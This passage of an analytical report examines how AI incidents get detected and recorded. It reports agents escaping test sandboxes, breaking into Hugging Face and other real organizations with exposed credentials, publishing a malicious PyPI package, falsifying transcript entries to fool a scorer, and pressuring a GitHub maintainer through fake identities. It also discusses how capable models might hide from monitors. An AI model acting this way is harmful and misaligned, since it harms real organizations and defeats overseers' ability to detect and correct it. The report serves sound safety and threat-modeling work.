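|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models and three organizations | From April | July 24 | Anthropic | July 30 | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Confirmed around September 19 | Up to 141 days |
| OpenAI agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials | May 13 and 26 | Unclear | OpenAI | August 26 | Up to 105 days |
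| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | OpenAI | September 10, to the government | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face's own systems | July 11 to 13 | By July 13; traced on July 20 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | July 16; source named on July 21 | At most 2 days; 9 days to trace |
| Agents in UK government tests and GitHub users | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | The testers | By August 26 | About 3 days |
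| Agents run by Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI's website | October 20 | Unclear | Epoch AI | By November 16 | Up to 27 days |
| ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, and the software company WorkOS | October 25 | October 30 | WorkOS | By November | 5 days |

The list is certainly incomplete. The newsletter The Signal cites a September 4 Reuters report about OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website, a previously undisclosed breakout. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* mentions other OpenAI cases in test environments run by outside companies.

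The short lags of the October cases are not evidence of faster detection, because the data are right-truncated. A late-October case that took as long to find as Anthropic's earliest one would not appear before January 2027.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, was supposed to run without internet access, but agents could download software through an internal server called Artifactory. The agents discovered that they could also leave messages for one another there and use flaws in the server to reach the internet.

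The evaluation organization METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how the agents found other people's Hugging Face credentials online and uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and run the agents' commands. The agents went from a single server process to administrator control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

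OpenAI had noticed parts of this behavior well before the attack. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and unauthorized internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found agents exchanging messages through Artifactory, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

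Another alert came on July 5, after heavy agent traffic knocked Artifactory offline. This time responders found an unauthorized account and signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They shut it down, blocked the flaws they knew about and let testing resume on July 7. Agents reached the internet the next day through a different flaw. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the message board or its significance.

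Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as a company that missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Staff at a federal agency missed a CISA red team in much the same way.

Hugging Face detected the agents itself. Dubach, summarizing the company's timeline, writes that they entered its production systems on July 11 and that it cut off their access on July 13. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it knew only that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, not which model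 powered it.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A separate attack, in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, revealed the connection. That attack set off an alert on July 19, and responders investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the July attack.

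Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence, so the companies would probably have made the connection eventually. Without that connection, the attack would still have been recorded, but attributed to an unknown agent with an unknown owner.

### The record kept growing after disclosure

OpenAI named its models as the source on July 21. A week later it added that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026). The technical report of August 26 described events in May that were unrelated to ExploitGym.

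On May 13, an agent in a training run could not find a protein database file it needed. It guessed that the file had come from Hugging Face and searched there using a credential that someone had accidentally exposed online. On May 26, agents found six more exposed credentials, used them to create a repository on the site, and set up a small program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that either episode contributed to the July attack. Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure covered only that attack, so the May episodes might never have become public without OpenAI's later investigation.

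Hugging Face, the victim, could see which files the agents took but not why they took them, so its evidence was of limited use for a threat model. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the solutions to their test. METR concluded from the transcripts and messages that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

METR's account fits the sequence of events better. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a code and to reject any they had not earned. Knowing how the scorer worked might have solved that problem, but stealing answers would not have. METR understands that the scorer in fact made no such check.

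### Anthropic searches 141,006 runs

Anthropic found its cases because of OpenAI's disclosure. Two days after OpenAI named its models, Anthropic began to review its cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about 1 in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into a real organization's systems, with four of the six involving the same organization.

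In each run, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that hosted the tests.

In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

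Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told employees to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was a security company's malware scanner. Claude got credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

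In the remaining incident, an internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

Anthropic found all three incidents by July 24, a day after the review started, and began notifying the organizations on July 27. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. At least those two break-ins would probably have gone unrecorded without the review. A company that Claude had entered in April might already have lost the evidence by the time Anthropic called if it kept only ninety days of logs.

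PyPI's security systems detected one part of the Mythos 5 incident when it happened and automatically removed the package as malware. An analyst with only PyPI's record would have had no obvious reason to suspect that an AI model in a test had written the package.

The discoveries also depended on one another. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, OpenAI recognized its own models, and Anthropic then went looking for similar cases. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, Anthropic might not have searched when it did, and the public record for July could have been nearly empty. The number of known cases rose steeply that summer partly because companies had started looking for them.

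Anthropic's search also covered only cybersecurity tests, in which people expect a model to attack something. A similar search would not have included OpenAI's May incidents, which happened in other work, including a run in which an agent needed a protein database. Anthropic's figure of 1 in 23,500 is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude does such things in training or ordinary use.

### What a transcript search can miss

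A transcript search most resembles Bilge and Dumitras's search for zero-day attacks in old data from Symantec's customers. Such a search can find past events that nobody noticed at the time, but only if the searchers know what to look for and the records are complete.

The choice of search terms strongly affected what METR's investigation found. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the flaws that agents had exploited. OpenAI later searched for any transcript that mentioned the message board's location and supplied 1,196, some of which were in the first set. The broader search revealed many agents that the narrower one had missed, and METR substantially revised its account.

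METR then tested how complete the larger collection was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing small pieces, so METR could see a little over 90 percent of that activity.

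In this rare case, investigators could estimate the probability of detecting AI misbehavior because they had two records of the same events. The estimate applies only to agents that used the main board. METR and OpenAI both found agents exchanging files in other places, and an agent that worked alone would not have written any messages to trace.

Agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, METR found false entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents did this to fool the scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. All the falsified entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

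Successful tampering would be harder to find because it is meant to hide evidence. METR argues that if agents had managed to erase their tracks, it would expect to see some intermediate attempts, and it saw none. That argument is reasonable for this incident, but METR could not rule out successful tampering. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems after the period METR studied and before OpenAI copied the message board.

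The transcripts were also too long for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so METR had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. One agent left out a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to accept the explanations that agents in the transcripts gave for their own behavior, which made deception look more innocent. METR had to do this work with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it gave a misleading picture.

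METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that, by METR's own standards, a full inquiry might take weeks or months and would also trace the behavior to the training that produced it. The August investigation did not cover the role of training or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI used AI tools to review millions of runs from training and testing. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during the training that led to the main model in the attack. Agents' unauthorized communication with one another stayed at about the same rate, but the share that involved serious breaches, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

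OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight made its reviews better at finding the kinds of behavior seen in the attack. The same transcripts were in storage before July, and the trend was already in them. The search is therefore good evidence that stored data can reveal a pattern that live monitoring missed, but weaker evidence about kinds of misbehavior that nobody has yet thought to search for.

### 122 runs with a known total

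The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. To measure what the models could do at their most capable, it gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. The agent had created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

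It then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and manual reading by experts, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Two of the actions came from a single GPT-5.6 Sol run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
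| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

AISI's figures are real rates because it knows how many times it ran each model and what happened in the runs where nothing went wrong. The list of public incidents cannot provide such rates. A list with one case for Mythos 5 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol would make the two models look alike.

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one agent. If that agent had behaved differently, several of the other runs might have included none of these actions, so the 21 percent figure is much less certain than it would be if the 43 runs had been independent.

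AISI found one run through the live alert and the rest through the review. Because AISI stopped everything so quickly, we can't know whether other runs would have set off alerts. But the monitoring was not designed to watch these tests, and it raised the alert because the agent had used Tor. An agent that contacted the same maintainer over an ordinary connection might not have triggered one.

People outside AISI had also noticed something wrong. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. Neither had AISI's transcripts, and an agent using fake identities looks much like a human attacker using them. Without AISI's alert, the only record of the episode might have been a rejected change on GitHub.

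AISI's share of runs with unsanctioned actions is about 1,900 times Anthropic's share of runs with a break-in. This ratio is very weak evidence of which organization's tests were more dangerous. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into a real organization. AISI also allowed internet access throughout, and some of its prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. Experts can examine AISI's 122 runs much more closely than Anthropic's 141,006, so Anthropic's search may have missed a larger share of what happened.

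Both sets of tests probably overstate how often the same models would do such things for ordinary customers. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Some agents also seem to have confused real systems with simulated ones. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. AISI's technical paper, as Willison quotes it, calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

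This is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, since mistaking the real world for a test may have made behavior worse.

### Two cases from October

Epoch AI, a research organization, owns a mathematics test called FrontierMath. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents started probing Epoch's live website on October 20. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognized the substitution and returned to the real server.

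Epoch noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

Five days after the probing began, an AI hacking tool called ARTEX got into WorkOS, an American software company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that ARTEX found an old internal application exposed to the internet, logged in with an easily guessed identifier and copied customer data in bulk. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on October 30, after the copying had finished. A security researcher then came forward and said that the tool had escaped from his test environment. WorkOS and an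 outside investigator checked and confirmed his technical evidence.

In both cases the victim could detect the traffic but needed the tester to explain it. If the researcher had kept quiet, WorkOS might have recorded an ordinary data theft. A catalog of AI incidents will miss a break-in recorded that way, even when the victim discovers and reports it.

Heavy traffic also helped expose both cases. An agent that sends tens of thousands of requests, or copies everything it can reach, is much easier to notice than one that logs in once and takes a single file. Agents given impossible tasks tend to generate this kind of traffic. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

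The recorded cases may overstate the role of impossible tasks, because agents that get stuck keep trying and are easier to detect. But this can't fully explain the pattern, because Anthropic found its cases by reading transcripts, where conspicuous activity matters less, and in two of its three incidents Claude had also been unable to reach its intended target.

### How incidents become catalog entries

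Published AI incidents also pass through an editor. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1, a month after Anthropic's disclosure, and has an AI-written summary. The entry combines the three break-ins and attributes them to misconfigured test environments.

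That is close to Anthropic's own view that the incidents were more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. This reading is reasonable because the models had been told something false. But the same description covers three models that behaved very differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Someone counting entries would see one malfunction, although the transcripts contain six runs and at least three different reactions.

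### When people use AI to attack

Deliberate misuse of AI is harder to detect than the cases above, in which the developer or tester was running the agents and could look up what they had done. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the chatbot's provider may have the only transcript. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, cannot see how people use each other's chatbots. If attackers run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no provider can see what they do with it.

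The best-known case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude in September 2025 and published a report that November. According to the report, the attackers used Claude to do most of the work of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK.

The case passed every filter. The attackers left a trace by using an American company's service, and Anthropic kept the records, recognized the pattern, investigated, named a culprit and decided to publish. That gave MITRE's editors a public report to encode. If a group had done the same things with a model on its own servers, the case would have been stopped at the first filter, because no AI provider would have had a trace of it. The victims might still have found the intrusion, but the record would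 probably have listed stolen passwords and network scans without mentioning AI.

Nearly all the evidence behind the ATT&CK entry came from one company's observations of its own product. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise with the report, so other security companies had little to compare with their own data. The entry is good evidence that attackers have used AI in this way, but it can't show how common such campaigns are or whether attackers prefer Claude to models whose providers publish less.

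## Arguments: what the bias implies for threat models of AI systems

A threat model based on recorded AI incidents may have the same bias as one based on an intrusion catalog. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers and outside assessors base their threat models of AI systems largely on misbehavior that someone has observed.
2. People notice clumsy misbehavior more often than careful misbehavior.
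3. More capable models are better at concealing their misbehavior.
4. These threat models therefore understate the most capable adversary.

AI developers and assessors have made much of this argument themselves, but each premise needs some qualification.

### How much do threat models depend on sightings?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily itself and released to a small group of customers. The main worry is that a model could use its access to an organization to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. Anthropic lists six ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models. A developer can draw up such a list by thinking about what a model has access to, without waiting for a model to do anything on the list.

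Sightings matter more when a developer estimates how likely a model is to try these things. For this estimate, Anthropic relies on audits, early internal use, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model can act covertly. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 drew on similar evidence.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by their means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Assessors can test means by giving a model hard tasks, although a model that sandbags would look weaker than it is. They have no equally direct test of motive, so they depend more on the behavior observed in models so far. Detection bias is therefore likely to distort estimates of motive the most.

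### Which misbehavior gets noticed?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and tried to conceal something. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch every case on the list.

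An agent that had erased its logs would have been much less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that there may be far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

This catalog also depends on what companies publish. Of the 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have disclosed more than other companies, so someone who counted incidents by company might conclude, without good evidence, that its models behave much worse. METR's agreements for its risk report also let companies withdraw silently before they approved the release of any private information.

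A catalog of user complaints would also be incomplete, because users miss some misbehavior. OpenAI had AI systems review millions of conversations for violations of its rules on how models should behave. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation, but the reviewers also found some misbehavior that users apparently could not perceive.

### Does capability help a model hide?

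Concealment takes skill, so a more capable model should be better at hiding its behavior if it tries. Anthropic considers a model that concludes it must avoid detection, and so either does nothing harmful or acts only in ways that stay unnoticed for months. The company accepts that good behavior would not then be sufficient evidence that the model was safe. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that future models may learn to omit or disguise the written reasoning that researchers now read for signs of trouble.

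But monitors also improve, since developers can use one capable model to watch another. Detection therefore depends on how well a model hides compared with how well its monitor finds what it hides. A model also needs a reason to hide, and many of the agents in the 2026 incidents seem to have been trying to complete a task or get a high score rather than hide from their developers. A more capable model could even be easier to catch if it attempts more and has no reason to be careful.

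The premises imply that a clean record is weaker evidence against careful misbehavior than against clumsy misbehavior. Careful misbehavior may still be rare, so the premises don't establish that a dangerous, well-hidden model exists.

For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is pursuing a harmful goal. If the model would act clumsily and monitoring would expose it 95 percent of the time, finding nothing reduces that chance to about 0.6 percent. If the model would act carefully and monitoring would expose it only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. The developer should remain more uncertain in the second case, but has no reason to raise the estimate above 10 percent.

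### What developers can do that network defenders cannot

Developers can monitor and log everything a model does on their own systems, but this helps only if the automated checks work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary of the company's assessment, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers (automated filters) for chemical and biological threats had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier. A lack of alerts from those classifiers during the gap would have been poor evidence that nobody was misusing the models.

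A developer can also put a model in the same situation a thousand times, then change one detail and run it again, which nobody can do with an espionage group. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings too, although Anthropic says it has done only a limited amount of this on recent models.

Developers can plant faults to measure how often auditors find them, and they can also test how easily faults arise. Anthropic tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. However, it ran these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models and has limited confidence that the result applies to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable.

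Perhaps the most important difference between espionage groups and AI models is that weaker models come first. An espionage group can practice in private until it is good at hiding, but a developer can watch each generation of models, and an early model with a harmful tendency may be too clumsy to conceal it. Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not have reliably hidden coherent harmful goals across so much use. Since nobody saw signs of such goals, Anthropic's training methods probably don't tend to produce them, which is some evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't have them either.

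This argument works if a harmful tendency appears before the skill to hide it. If the skill comes first, or if both appear in one large jump between models, the developer gets no warning. Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between earlier releases. It rated the overall risk as "very low" in April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" by August.

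### Why the bias could be worse for AI

Developers train models to stop the misbehavior they have noticed, so training tends to remove the most visible faults first. Suppose a model has 100 conspicuous faults and 100 subtle ones. In each round, auditors find 80 percent of the remaining conspicuous faults and 5 percent of the remaining subtle ones, and training removes everything they find.

Between the start of the first round and the start of the fourth, the number of faults falls by 57 percent, from 200 to about 87, and nearly all of those left are subtle. The number the auditors find falls by 94 percent, from 85 in the first round to about 5 in the fourth, so it overstates the improvement. Real training might do better, because removing a visible fault could also remove subtle ones with the same cause, or worse, if the model learns to misbehave less visibly.

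Copies of a model also share blind spots, and so do copies of a monitor. Human attackers differ, so a defender who misses one group may catch another. Suppose 100 copies of a model each try once to get past a monitor that has a 5 percent chance of catching any given attempt. If detections are independent, the monitor has a 99.4 percent chance of catching at least one copy. But if the monitor recognizes 5 percent of the tricks a model might use, and every copy uses the same trick, the chance of catching any of them is still 5 percent.

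The similarity can also help the developer. Once someone catches one copy using a trick, the developer can search the transcripts of all the others for it.

### Herley's objection

If good behavior could always be a sign of skillful hiding, no observation could count in a model's favor. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes a similar problem in computer security. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because a break-in may still happen. So nobody can refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary for security, since that would require showing that some system is secure without it.

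Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. His experience does not refute the claim that someone will eventually guess such a password, because the claim has no deadline. New attacks can justify adding a defense, but if claims like this cannot be refuted, no evidence can justify removing one, so defenses accumulate. Someone who followed the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts could have to memorize the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

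Herley criticizes claims about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough to test them. Claims about "a sufficiently capable model" have the same flaw. A developer that accepted every such claim would keep adding restrictions without knowing which ones mattered.

Focusing on highly capable hidden adversaries can also distract defenders from ordinary ones. CISA's red team used a known flaw and a phishing email to get into a federal agency, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials people had left online. A developer that prepared only for superhuman deception might fail to secure its passwords. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* adds that most examples of misaligned behavior come from scenarios built to provoke it, and that deceptive behavior is rare outside the lab.

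These are good reasons to deal with known methods first, but a simple method isn't necessarily easy to detect. Volt Typhoon relied on stolen passwords and kept its access to some victims for at least five years. Deception by AI models may also look rarer outside the lab because it is harder to notice there.

Herley's argument also assumes that people recognize a bad outcome when it occurs, so that a single successful attack can refute a claim that some defense is sufficient. Careful attackers undermine this assumption. The engineers at Natanz saw their centrifuges fail without knowing that anyone had attacked them. A developer's claim that its monitoring is good enough may therefore be just as hard to refute as a critic's claim that it never will be.

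### Claims that could fail

Herley proposes that people who recommend a defense should state the conditions under which it should make an observable difference. If no difference appears then, their claim is wrong. Similarly, *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to recommend that researchers improve security claims by looking for counterexamples.

A useful claim in an AI threat model includes a capability, a detection probability and a test. "A capable model could sabotage our research unnoticed" has none of these. A developer could instead claim that its monitors catch at least half of its best current model's attempts to insert flaws into safety research code. The developer could then instruct the model to make 100 attempts and reject the claim if the monitors catch fewer than 40. If the attempts are independent, this test would reject a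 true claim less than 2 percent of the time.

The same test could also refute a pessimistic prediction. If someone predicts that the model will evade the monitors nine times in ten and the monitors catch 60 of the 100 attempts, the prediction was wrong. Neither result settles what a future model could do, so the developer would have to repeat the test for each new model.

### What 1,000 clean runs can rule out

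Suppose an auditor watches 1,000 independent runs of a model and sees no sabotage. If sabotage occurs in a fraction r of runs and the auditor notices a fraction p of the cases, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − rp)^1000

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 runs of an AI system and finds no sabotage. The 95 percent upper limit on the sabotage rate is the rate at which the chance of finding none would be 5 percent. If the auditor notices every case, that limit is about 0.3 percent, so the true rate is probably lower than that. If the auditor notices only 5 percent of cases, the limit is 0.3 percent divided by 0.05, or about 6 percent, which means about 60 of the 1,000 runs could have included sabotage.

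This auditor would need about 20,000 clean runs to bring the limit back down to 0.3 percent. If the auditor noticed only 0.3 percent of cases, 1,000 runs could all look clean even if every one contained sabotage.

Evaluation awareness raises the limit further. If the model recognizes half of the runs as tests and behaves well in those, the 6 percent limit becomes 12 percent for situations it thinks are real. If every copy uses a trick that the auditor can't see, p is zero and no number of clean runs can set a limit.

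### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in tests

Even a failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 failures in every million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) develops a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it refuses in one test may have a small chance of succeeding in another. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each request. A developer can therefore learn how likely a model was to comply even from tests in which it refused. Network defenders have no comparable way to measure how close an intruder came to attacking them.

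Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest value tends to grow as the number of requests grows. To predict how fast, the researchers convert each probability q into a score:

score = −ln(−ln q)

If the highest scores follow a pattern common among extreme values, each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the expected highest score by about the same amount. The researchers estimate that amount from the ten highest scores in the test and use it to predict the highest score for larger numbers of requests.

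For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1 in 100 have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.06 percent, a score of −2, and the highest is 1.1 percent, a score of −1.5. A tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore adds 0.5 to the highest score. The worst of 100,000 requests should score about −0.5, a probability of 19 percent, although no request in the test came close to that.

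Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were imprecise, but they underestimated the worst case only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fit a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or shutdown-avoiding answers to multiple-choice questions, but warn that models might act differently in open-ended situations.

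The forecasting method is of limited use against detection bias. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of requests in the original test, but a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, which would be false if attackers adapted to a model's defenses. The forecasts would also be unreliable if a model behaved differently when it detected a test.

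The method also requires a way to recognize the behavior when it occurs. In the chemical tests, the researchers could look for a particular sentence or keyword in the model's answer, but subtle sabotage has no such keyword. The method can therefore help a developer predict rare behavior only if auditors would recognize it.

### Correcting the counts, step by step

A developer can correct its counts of agent misbehavior by measuring how likely its reviewers are to detect each kind. Suppose the reviewers check 100,000 agent runs, and the developer counts the cases they find of each kind, excluding false alarms. It then plants 100 examples of each kind among ordinary transcripts and counts how many the reviewers find. For each kind, dividing the number of real cases found by the share of planted examples found gives an estimate of how often it occurred in the 100,000 runs.

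The numbers in this table are invented.

| Behavior | Sightings | Planted examples found | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a test in order to pass it | 240 | 80 of 100 | 300 |
| Using a password without permission | 30 | 50 of 100 | 60 |
| Reporting a check that the agent never ran | 12 | 20 of 100 | 60 |
| Mislabeling transcripts to influence a later decision | 0 | 5 of 100 | Up to about 60 |
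| Misbehaving only when nobody is watching | 0 | No valid test | No limit |

Unauthorized password use looks two and a half times as common as false reports about checks in the original counts, but equally common after the correction. The corrected counts are still rough. Finding 20 of 100 planted examples is compatible with a true detection probability of 13 to 29 percent, so the 12 false reports could stand for 41 to 95, even before allowing for chance in the number of sightings. Real misbehavior may also be harder to find than planted examples, in which case the corrected counts would be too low.

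The developer should then add behavior that has appeared only in tests. Anthropic describes simulations in which agents mislabeled transcripts to shape later outcomes, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and coached people to disclose confidential information. The company considers these early warning signs, although none were real-world incidents. In the invented example, if 5 percent of cases are detected, zero sightings in 100,000 runs give an upper limit of about 60 cases. But finding 5 of 100 planted examples is also compatible with a detection probability of 1.6 percent, which would raise the limit to about 180.

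The developer cannot calculate a limit on the risk from a model that misbehaves only when nobody is watching, because such a model would behave well in any test it recognized. The developer should still list this behavior and state that the risk has no known limit, because omitting it would suggest that the risk is zero, and inventing a probability would suggest that someone had measured it.

Restricting what the model can do would reduce this risk, but more sightings of other behavior would not. For example, Anthropic does not let Mythos Preview manage access controls, though it concedes that the model still has the opportunity to attempt most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered.

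Capability tests can also show how much damage a hidden model could do. METR assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in early 2026 they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. A developer could tie its restrictions to such results, tightening them when a new model can do more and relaxing them when tests show that better safeguards would stop it.
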